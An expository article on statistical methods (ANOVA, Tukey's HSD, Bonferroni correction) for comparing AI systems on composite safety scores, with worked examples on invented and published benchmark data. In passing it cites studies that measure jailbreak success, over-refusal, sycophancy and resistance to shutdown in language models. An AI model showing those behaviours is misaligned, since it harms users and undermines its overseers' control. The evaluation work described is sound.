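# Bonferroni-corrected ANOVA and Tukey's HSD for comparing AI systems on composite safety scores

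## Scores, error rates and the problem of many comparisons

Analysis of variance (ANOVA), Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test and the Bonferroni correction are statistical procedures for deciding whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. Long used in agriculture, medicine and psychology, they also help AI safety evaluators judge which systems are safer than others. A system may be a model, or one model under a particular set of instructions. The evaluator gives every system the same test items, which are prompts, and scores each response for safety. The scores are then reduced to one composite safety score per system, which usually combines weighted sub-scores for different harms, such as privacy and self-harm.

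### One comparison

The table shows invented scores for four systems, A to D. Each system answered the same eight prompts, and each response received a composite score from 0 (plainly harmful) to 100 (entirely safe).

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 85 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 45 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| 6 | 75 | 75 | 65 | 80 |
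| 7 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| **Mean** | 80 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 70 |
| **Standard deviation** | 11.3 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| **Standard error** | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

A leads D by ten points, but whether that makes A the safer system depends on what the eight prompts represent. If only those eight matter, A did better, and the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the systems' answers. Usually, though, the prompts stand in for the thousands that users might type, and a different eight would have given different means. This variation is called sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistical treatment of AI evaluations on this idea, treating the questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which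 is performance on the questions at hand, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The standard deviation measures how far a system's individual scores typically lie from its mean, about 11 points for A. The standard error measures how far the mean itself typically lies from the value it would take over the whole population of prompts. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so for A it is 11.3/√8, or 4.0, and halving it requires four times as many prompts. The gap between A and D has a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.6²), or about 6.1 points, so a ten-point lead is only about 1.6 standard errors.

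A significance test quantifies that impression. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and D would have the same mean score over the whole population of prompts. If that were true, an evaluator would still see a gap of ten points or more in either direction about one time in eight. This probability, 0.125, is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant. The p-value measures how unusual the scores would be if A and D were equally safe, so it does not mean there is a 12.5% chance that they are. The calculation also treats the two columns as separate samples, although both systems answered the same prompts. Accounting for this gives a smaller standard error.

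The test can fail in two ways. A false positive (Type I error) means declaring A safer than D when the two are equally safe, and the 5% threshold limits that risk to one in twenty for a single test. A false negative (Type II error) means missing a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. If A is truly ten points safer than D and the scores vary as much as they do in the table, a test on eight prompts per system would be significant only about one time in three. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would require about 25 prompts per system.

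Small gaps take far more prompts to detect, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. In Miller's example, two models are scored on a scale from 0 to 1, and the question-by-question difference between them has a variance of 1/9. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with 80% power at the 5% threshold then takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000.

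Public leaderboards often rank models on benchmarks too small to reliably detect the gaps they display. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five open models on four tasks, for 40 pairwise comparisons, and checked whether each benchmark was large enough to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. The benchmark was too small in 11 of the 40 comparisons, including every one with a gap of two percentage points or less. Every gap above five points passed. This standard is stricter than significance alone, because it requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, while p < 0.05 requires only about 1.96.

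### From one comparison to many

So far the evaluator has tested one pair, but four systems form six pairs (A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D). Each of k systems pairs with k − 1 others, and halving the product to avoid counting each pair twice gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows quickly with k. The table below assumes that all the systems are equally safe, so every significant result is a false positive, and that the evaluator tests each pair at the 5% threshold.

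| Systems | Pairs | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 7 | 21 | 1.05 | 66% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | over 99.9% |

The third column is the number of pairs times 0.05. The last column is the chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. For six tests, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one is about 26%.

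Pairwise tests are not independent, however. If D happens to get prompts it handles well, it looks good against A, B and C all at once. Fewer evaluations therefore contain any false positives than if the tests were independent, but those that do tend to contain several. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions 2,000 times. At least one of the six uncorrected tests was significant in 19% of the runs, which is below the 26% expected from independent tests but still almost four times the nominal 5%. The overlap between tests helps little with 20 systems. If the systems are equally safe and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly in an uncorrected test is about 92%. The overlap does not change the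 expected number of false positives, which stays at 9.5.

A family of comparisons is the set of tests over which an evaluator wants to limit false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in that family. Bonferroni's and Tukey's methods both aim to hold this rate at 5%, rather than the error rate of each test.

The family of comparisons depends on the claims the evaluator intends to make, not on a statistical rule. For a leaderboard, Kotawala distinguishes two natural choices, the gaps between neighbors in the ranking and the gaps between all pairs. With ten models, the first family has nine comparisons and the second has 45. Either is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing any p-values. Choosing afterwards defeats the purpose of the correction. Someone who looks at the invented table, sees that A is highest and D lowest, and tests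 only that pair has in effect searched all six pairs for the widest gap. The family also includes comparisons that the evaluator ran but left out of the paper, as Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*.

Safety studies can state their family of comparisons plainly when the design allows it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) planned 18 comparisons, three pairs of prompt conditions for each of six models, and corrected for exactly those 18. Sixteen remained significant after correction. The study labeled all later tests exploratory and left them uncorrected.

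A reanalysis by Chandrahas of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions, shows how much the family of comparisons matters. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbors. After a correction for all 36 pairs (Holm's method, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni's), three of the eight were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. An ordinary two-proportion test on the same accuracies gives those three gaps p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so an evaluator testing any one of them alone would have called it significant. Three is probably an overcount, because only the overall accuracies were public and a test on the item-by-item answers would have had more power.

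### The usual sequence

Evaluators who test composite scores tend to start by combining each system's sub-scores into one safety score. They then run an ANOVA on all the systems together to test whether their means could all be equal, with the visible differences due to chance. The test uses the F statistic, which is the ratio of the spread between the systems' means to the scatter of scores within each system. Because this is a single test, the risk of a false positive is 5% however many systems are compared. A significant result indicates that at least one mean differs from the others, but doesn't identify which one.

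In the last step, the evaluator compares pairs of systems using a method that accounts for the number of comparisons, such as Tukey's test or a Bonferroni-corrected threshold. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the overall test gave false positives in 5.2% of runs and the Bonferroni-corrected pairwise tests in 4.2%, compared with 19% for uncorrected pairwise tests.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scores models for safety in ten domains (groups of prompts about one kind of harm), then runs a one-way ANOVA followed by Tukey's test, which for 20 models means comparing 190 pairs. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same sequence to compare seven ways of prompting a model, which makes 21 pairs.

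### How often evaluators test at all

Most papers that introduce language model benchmarks don't use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. The best count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 of these papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 16.0%, or about 71 papers, did so. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites this figure as the share that report any statistics, and calls statistics an afterthought in AI evaluation.

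The 16% includes papers that only printed error bars, so the share that tested pairwise differences and corrected for the number of comparisons is at most 16%. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement was only moderate where two reviewers coded the same paper, so the figure's decimal place means little. These limitations don't change the general finding that such testing is uncommon.

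*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, the range of plausible values around an estimate (for a mean, roughly two standard errors either way). In 79% of them, the main or only measure was a proportion of passes and failures. About 94% did acknowledge uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes how leaderboards commonly rank models by a single average score, without showing which differences between pairs of models the data support.

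Government agencies have begun to ask for more statistical analysis in AI evaluations. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for public comment a draft guide with three main sections, one of which covers analysis and reporting. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals but often don't name a method, so people with small evaluations have to guess. NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, advises in *Best Practice* (2026) that the number of test items affects statistical power, which evaluators can check with a power analysis. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results.

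When evaluators do run significance tests, the results vary considerably. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions, and only two of the 12 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were significant at the 5% threshold, even without a correction for running 12 tests. The paper concludes that the scores support tiers of models, not a strict order. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), 34 of 36 pairwise differences remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, a looser standard than controlling the family-wise error rate. The two exceptions were both pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

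## How composite safety scores are built

To build a composite safety score, an evaluator decides which direction counts as safe for each sub-score, puts the sub-scores on a common scale, weights them, and combines them into a single number. Any of these four choices can change which system ranks first, even before the evaluator runs a significance test. Official statisticians have long ranked countries this way. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) divides the work into ten steps and makes transparency the guiding principle, because the builders of some earlier indices had lost people's trust by documenting their methods and data poorly.

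### Pointing every sub-score the same way

Some safety measures rise as a system gets safer, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests, and others fall, such as the attack success rate (the share of attacks that draw out a harmful answer). If an evaluator averaged these two rates in raw form, their changes would partly cancel. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* therefore has index builders reverse some indicators before weighting and combining them, so that a higher value always means better performance. Subtracting a rate from 1 reverses it, so an attack success rate of 0.30 becomes a resistance score of 0.70.

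In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues built composite safety scores for 24 models from five benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias, and its score is the share of correct answers. For the other four, two LLM judges (language models that score other systems' responses) rated how harmless each response was. The team put all five results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less risk, and averaged them.

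Refusal scores are harder to orient. One of the five benchmarks, XSTest, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on a computer. A system that refused everything would pass every harmful prompt and fail every harmless one. The evaluator has to decide whether refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, makes a system less safe or only less useful. Kaiyom and colleagues count it against the system. That is reasonable, but the composite then combines two behaviors that tend to move in opposite directions, which turns out to have a large statistical drawback.

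### Putting the sub-scores on one scale

Sub-scores may arrive as percentages, as ratings from 1 to 5 or as counts of incidents. The most common way to make them comparable is min-max scaling, which stretches each sub-score so that the worst system in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1:

scaled score = (raw score − lowest in the pool) / (highest in the pool − lowest in the pool)

Both endpoints are other systems' scores, so a system's scaled score can change when a rival joins or leaves, even if its own answers don't. Results from HELM AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark that tests models against risk categories taken from company policies and government regulations, illustrate the size of this effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists the October 2025 scores of eight models in four categories. GPT-5 had the highest average, followed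 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The table gives the raw scores of the top two, then their scaled scores in the full pool of eight and in a pool of the top three.

| Category | Claude, raw | GPT-5, raw | Claude, pool of 8 | GPT-5, pool of 8 | Claude, pool of 3 | GPT-5, pool of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Content safety risks | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
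| Societal risks | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Mean** | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 leads in the pool of eight, and Claude leads by a wide margin in the pool of three. The reversal comes mostly from content safety, where GPT-5 scores 0.05 below Claude. That gap is a small part of the range among all eight models (0.51 to 0.88) but most of the range among the top three (0.81 to 0.88). The OECD handbook warns that outliers can become "unintended benchmarks" when a builder rescales the data, and removing five weak models had a similar effect here.

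Standardizing, which means subtracting the pool's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, also makes each system's score depend on the pool. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the endpoints of each scale in advance. For example, a rating from 1 to 5 can become (rating − 1)/4 whatever the other systems scored, and a percentage needs no rescaling.

A third approach compares each system with a fixed reference. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, describes a five-step scale from low to high risk for each of seven hazard categories. Most grades depend on how a system compares with a reference model, chosen separately for each category as the least safe of three good open models. A system with more than four times the reference's rate of unsafe responses is high risk, and one with half the reference's rate or less is moderate-low.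 Only the best grade, low risk, has an absolute cutoff, at 0.1% unsafe responses. The working group considered absolute cutoffs easy to understand but hard to justify with so little evidence about what rate of unsafe responses is tolerable. It also considered ranking systems by decile, but objected that this penalizes a safe system when others are even safer.

The reference model's rate of unsafe responses ranged from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A system that gave unsafe responses 1.4% of the time in both categories would therefore be rated high risk for weapons and moderate-low risk for sex-related crimes. This difference in strictness comes from how the reference model happened to behave, not from a judgment about harm. An evaluator may still want a stricter standard for weapons, since an unsafe response about them could do more damage.

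### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual default, and they are as much a judgment as any others. On the raw AIR-Bench scores they put GPT-5 ahead, 0.93 to 0.90. Now suppose that a company building a chatbot for teenagers cares mostly about harmful content, and gives the four categories weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the table:

- Claude: 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.898
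- GPT-5: 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.881

Claude now leads GPT-5. It scores 0.05 higher on content safety and 0.02 higher on societal risks, the two tie on legal and rights-related risks, and GPT-5 scores 0.17 higher on system and operational risks. Claude leads when content safety has more than half the total weight, or when system and operational risks have less than about 12%, if the other three categories split the remaining weight equally in each case.

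A significance test on the composite doesn't account for uncertainty about the weights. With enough prompts, GPT-5 could be significantly safer than Claude under one set of weights and significantly less safe under another. The OECD handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the builder recomputes the ranking under other defensible weights, scalings and ways of combining the sub-scores. For two systems, it is probably most useful to report the weights at which the ranking reverses, so that readers can check which system ranks higher under their own priorities.

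Weighting benchmarks equally also means weighting prompts very unequally. HELM Safety has five benchmarks, so BBQ, with 58,492 questions, and SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, each determine one fifth of the composite. A single response on SimpleSafetyTests can move the composite by 0.002. Averaging over all the prompts instead would give about 99% of the weight to BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, a benchmark of 38,961 attacks, and under 1% to the other three benchmarks together.

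### Combining the sub-scores

Suppose there are m sub-scores, s₁ to sₘ, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights w₁ to wₘ that add up to 1. The table shows five ways to combine them and the composite score each gives for the raw AIR-Bench scores with equal weights.

| Method | Formula | Claude | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Geometric mean | s₁^w₁ × … × sₘ^wₘ | 0.90 | 0.93 |
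| Minimum | smallest of s₁, …, sₘ | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Mean win rate | share of rivals beaten on each sub-score, averaged over the m sub-scores | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Distance to an ideal point | 1 − √(w₁(1 − s₁)² + … + wₘ(1 − sₘ)²) | 0.88 | 0.91 |

**Weighted mean.** HELM Safety uses a weighted mean with equal weights, and so does EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), a preliminary index of 17 models. The index is described as having four dimensions, but the three sub-scores it lists for each model are enough to reproduce the overall score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they are 74, 100 and 68, which average to 81. The index then converts the averages to letter grades, with an A starting at 80 and a B at 65. Sonnet gets an A. Claude Opus 4.6, two points lower at 79, gets a B, the same grade as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which is another 14 points lower at 65.

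A mean allows full compensation between domains, so a ten-point gain in one offsets a ten-point loss in another of equal weight, however bad the second already was, and a weak domain can be hidden. The other methods limit compensation to different degrees, except for the mean win rate, which solves a different problem.

A **geometric mean** lowers a system's composite score more than an ordinary mean does when one sub-score is poor. For example, sub-scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) combines four sub-scores this way for twelve models. The sub-scores measure how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded, how often the model gave confused replies, how much the jailbreaks raised the success rate over plain requests, and how much the success rate differed between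 two kinds of harm.

Pal min-max scaled the sub-scores before multiplying them, so the worst model on any sub-score gets a 0 there and a composite of 0. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest jailbreak success rate, 70.8%, and therefore a composite of 0. Llama-3.2-1B had the next highest rate, 65.6%, and a composite of about 20 out of 100. If Pal had left Qwen2.5-0.5B out of the pool, Llama-3.2-1B would have been the worst on that measure and its composite would have dropped to 0. Pal offers the composite only as a description of each model's profile, and a score built this way can't support much more.

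A composite score can be the minimum of its component scores. The MLCommons working group gave each system the lowest of its seven hazard grades to avoid overstating its safety. Five of the 13 models were rated high risk overall, but only three of those were high risk in every category. The group cautioned that grades from this early version of the benchmark were not meaningful signals about safety.

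Using the lowest domain score as the composite prevents strong domains from offsetting a weak one, which suits a setting where one serious weakness is disqualifying. Unlike a mean, though, the minimum is biased downward. Suppose a system is equally safe in seven domains, and sampling error gives each domain score a standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the seven scores will fall about 2.7 points below the true level on average, because the minimum selects the score that sampling error lowered most. Testing more domains, or using fewer prompts in each, therefore makes a system look less safe.

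**Mean win rate.** This method uses only the order of the systems on each sub-score and ignores the size of the gaps between them. For each sub-score, the evaluator calculates the share of other systems that a system beats, counting ties as half, and then averages these shares. The sub-scores don't need scaling because changing their units doesn't change the order. HELM, the Stanford project behind AIR-Bench and HELM Safety, used this method for its original general-purpose leaderboard.

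In the AIR-Bench example, the mean win rate is the only one of the five methods that ranks Claude first. Claude beats GPT-5 on two categories, ties on one and loses on one, and the size of that loss, 0.17, has no effect. The result also depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose the pool gained two models that scored 0.90 on system and operational risks and poorly on everything else. GPT-5 would beat them on all four categories, Claude would beat them on only three, and GPT-5 would move back into first place. A developer could arrange this by submitting two such models. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), which tested HELM's design choices, reported that the mean win rate was unreliable and open to gaming.

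**Distance to an ideal point.** *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 models by their distance from a perfect score on both safety and capability, to reward balance between the two. A system with 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other has the same simple average, 0.70, as a system with 0.7 on both. The distance formula gives the unbalanced system 0.64 and the balanced one 0.70, because squaring the shortfalls penalizes one large shortfall more than two moderate ones. The root mean square, which Li and colleagues also considered, scores the unbalanced system higher, at 0.73.

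The formula works just as well for several safety domains. But Li and colleagues' version doesn't produce a safety score, because a model can rise in their ranking by becoming more capable while its safety stays the same.

### The variance of a composite

The tests in later sections compare the spread between systems with the noise in each system's score. For a weighted mean, the same formula gives both. Take two sub-scores, S₁ and S₂. If they lie d₁ and d₂ away from their own means, the composite C lies w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ away from its mean. Squaring that gives w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + 2w₁w₂d₁d₂. The average value of d₁² is the variance of S₁, and the average value of d₁d₂ is the covariance of the two sub-scores, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. So:

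Var(C) = w₁² Var(S₁) + w₂² Var(S₂) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(S₁, S₂)

With more sub-scores there is one variance term for each and one covariance term for each pair. If all m sub-scores have equal weights and the same variance σ², and r is the average correlation between pairs, the formula simplifies to:

Var(C) = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Averaging m sub-scores divides the variance by m when the correlation r between them is 0. When r is 1, averaging doesn't reduce the variance, because every sub-score carries the same information.

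Sampling noise is the variance in one system's composite across different draws of prompts. If each domain has its own prompts, the sub-scores' errors are independent and the covariance terms are zero. The least precise sub-score can then account for most of the composite's variance. For example, a system that passes 90% of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests has a standard error of 3 points on that benchmark. With a weight of one fifth, this gives the HELM Safety composite a standard error of 0.6 points, even if the other four benchmarks had no error.

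Errors in the sub-scores are often correlated when several criteria are applied to the same response, as with the seven that *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* merges into one score. One unusual prompt can raise or lower all seven together. If their errors correlate at 0.6 on average, the composite's standard error is 81% of a single criterion's, compared with 38% if the errors were independent. Adding criteria with correlated errors therefore improves precision only a little, though it makes the study look more thorough.

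The formula also gives the variance of composite scores across systems. When sub-scores are correlated, their shared behavior is counted twice. Suppose three sub-scores have equal weights and the same variance σ², the first two correlate almost perfectly across systems, and the third is unrelated to either. The composite is then close to (2S₁ + S₃)/3, and its variance is about (4 + 1)σ²/9. The behavior behind the first two sub-scores accounts for about four fifths of that variance, and S₃ accounts for only about one fifth, despite its nominal weight of one third.

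Pal's composite has this problem, as Pal points out. The jailbreak success rate and the rise in success over plain requests correlate at 0.996 across the twelve models. This was almost inevitable, because the second is the first minus the success rate on plain requests, which was low for every model. The composite uses a geometric mean, whose logarithm is a weighted sum, so the same argument applies.

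Unequal spreads also change how much each sub-score influences the composite, even when all sub-scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the eight models in the AIR-Bench data, scores for system and operational risks have a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.14 for content safety. A category's share of the variance in the average is its weight times its covariance with the average, divided by the variance of the average. By this measure, system and operational risks account for 32% of the variance and content safety for 18%, although each has a nominal weight of 25%. An index's published weights therefore don't show how much each domain influences the ranking.

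### Whether safety is one quantity

The largest study so far of whether safety sub-scores all reflect one underlying trait, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found that they do not. The study used responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in all. If the sub-scores did all reflect one trait, double counting would do little harm, because any reasonable weights would produce much the same ranking.

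Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In the version that the team used, the probability that a model gives the safe response to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates abler models from less able ones. When θ equals b, the probability is one half. The team fitted this model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight abilities. It then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding how few underlying quantities (factors) could produce the correlations among the eight. This step used the 134 models that had a valid score on every prompt.

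A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% with an acceptable fit. The team named the three factors after the benchmarks that went together:

- **Refusal strictness** covers three benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) and, at the opposite end, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
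- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The evidence for exactly three is weaker than the evidence against one. Some statistical criteria favored two, and the team treats "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

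Sub-scores in a composite can oppose each other even when they are all oriented the same way. The team oriented all eight benchmarks so that higher meant better by each benchmark's own standard, as the usual advice requires. Yet models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The average correlation among the three was −0.18, and it rose to +0.78 when the team reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores.

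If the three sub-scores are standardized, the variance formula gives the composite a standard deviation across models of 0.46 before the reversal and 0.92 after it. The prompts and sampling noise are the same in both cases, so a test that compares the spread between systems with the noise would find far fewer differences before the reversal. The team saw a similar loss when it tried to reproduce each composite's full ranking from 25 well-chosen prompts. The rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after.

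The reversed composite measures refusal strictness very consistently, but a system that refused every request would rank first. The original composite penalizes such a system, as many evaluators would want, but it does so by adding two quantities that largely cancel. Changing signs or weights can't fix this, because the two scores describe a real trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where the benchmarks distinguish them, and justifying the weights in any score that combines them.

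Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns of conversation, covering 37 behaviors such as sycophancy, privacy protection and resistance to shutdown. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5. They analyzed the scores with principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of behaviors with the most variance. The first component captured 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, with a mean of 0.54. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment has a general factor, like the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Self-preservation was the only behavior negatively related to this factor, and only slightly.

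The scoring rubric is probably the most important of several differences between the studies that could explain their disagreement. Petrova and Burden's judge gave the top mark to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Each score therefore already accounted for the trade-off between caution and helpfulness that divides the benchmarks in the larger study.

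The way responses were scored may also have contributed to the difference between the two results. In Petrova and Burden's study, a single judge scored all 37 behaviors, and any general preference it had for some models' style would raise every correlation. The other study used each benchmark's own scoring method, and its three factors match those methods. Language models scored all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, a search for set phrases scored both on the contextual-harm factor, and a classifier and a text-similarity measure scored the two on the truthfulness factor. Some of the separation between the factors could therefore come from the scoring, although this wouldn't easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores run opposite to those on the other refusal benchmarks.

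The general factor may partly reflect capability. Across the 19 models with data on both, it correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability, so the two share about 52% of their variance. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may train for many of these behaviors at once. With only 24 models for 37 behaviors, the analysis had little power to detect a second factor. The 60.2% and 47% figures aren't directly comparable, because a principal component is chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible, while a factor accounts only for variance that the measures share.

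The larger study is the better guide for composites that combine existing benchmarks, especially if one measures over-refusal. Its factor analysis covers more than five times as many models, and a second analysis of the individual prompts also rejected a single dimension. Petrova and Burden's result suggests that one score can summarize a set of behaviors reasonably well when a single rubric already balances caution against helpfulness. Evaluators can check which case applies by correlating their sub-scores before choosing weights. If the sub-scores reflect separate abilities, testing each ability on its own enlarges the family of comparisons. With 20 models, three abilities make 570 pairs, compared with 190 for one composite.

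## One-way analysis of variance step by step

One-way ANOVA estimates the variance of individual composite scores in two ways, once from the scatter of scores within each system and once from the scatter of the systems' means. If the systems are equally safe, the two estimates should roughly agree.

### Splitting the variation

The model behind the test treats each score as a sum of three parts. In the notation of NIST's *The one-way ANOVA model and assumptions*:

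Yᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is system i's score on its jth prompt, μ is the overall mean, τᵢ is the difference between system i's mean and μ, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. In the invented table of systems A to D, the overall mean is 75. D scored 45 on prompt 4, which is 30 points below the overall mean. Five of those points are the difference between D's mean of 70 and the overall mean, and the other 25 are error, the difference between this score and D's mean.

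ANOVA splits all 32 scores this way, squares the parts and adds them up. The squares of the two parts add up exactly to the total, because the distances above and below each system's own mean cancel:

total sum of squares = between-system sum of squares + within-system sum of squares

The between-system part is the number of prompts times the sum of the squared distances of the four system means from the overall mean of 75, or 8 × (5² + 2.5² + 2.5² + 5²) = 500. The within-system part is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their own system's mean, or 900 + 650 + 800 + 1,200 = 3,550.

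The two sums of squares have different numbers of free quantities, so an evaluator can't compare them directly. The four means' distances from 75 must add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. That leaves three degrees of freedom, or k − 1 for k systems. Within each system, seven of the eight scores' distances from the system's mean are free for the same reason. That gives 28 degrees of freedom in all, or N − k for N scores. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and F is the ratio of the two mean squares.

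| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between systems | 500 | 3 | 166.7 | 1.31 |
| Within systems | 3,550 | 28 | 126.8 | |
| Total | 4,050 | 31 | | |

The within-system mean square, also called the mean square error (MSE), is the average of the systems' variances when every system has the same number of scores.

F is near 1 for equally safe systems because of how means behave. If individual scores have variance σ², the mean of eight scores has variance σ²/8. Multiplying the variance of the four means by 8 therefore gives another estimate of σ², and this is exactly what the between-system mean square does. Real differences between systems add to it. Cotter, in *ANOVA One Way*, gives the expected values:

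- Between-system mean square: σ² + Σnᵢτᵢ²/(k − 1), where nᵢ is the number of scores for system i
- MSE: σ²

The extra term is zero when all the means are equal and positive otherwise, so only a large F counts as evidence of a difference. With 3 and 28 degrees of freedom, F exceeds 2.95 in 5% of evaluations of equally safe systems. The invented scores give an F of 1.31 and a p-value of about 0.29, so they are not good evidence that any of the four systems differ.

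### The contemplative prompting study

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, another title for the paper cited above as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether instructions drawn from Buddhist thought make a model safer. They took 100 prompts from *AILuminate* (2025), a later version of the MLCommons safety benchmark, covering hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each prompt under seven techniques. The standard technique left the prompt unchanged, and the other six added instructions:

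- **Emptiness:** treat beliefs and goals as provisional.
- **Prior relaxation:** write out possible biases and harms first, then answer.
- **Non-duality:** treat the well-being of everyone involved as interdependent.
- **Mindfulness:** watch for biases and harmful impulses while answering.
- **Boundless care:** put the relief of suffering first.
- **Contemplative alignment:** combine all of these principles.

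GPT-4o also served as the judge, so it graded its own answers. It rated each response on seven criteria and gave an overall safety score from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 20% |
| Refusal clarity | 15% |
| Bias mitigation | 15% |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 10% |
| Wisdom depth | 15% |
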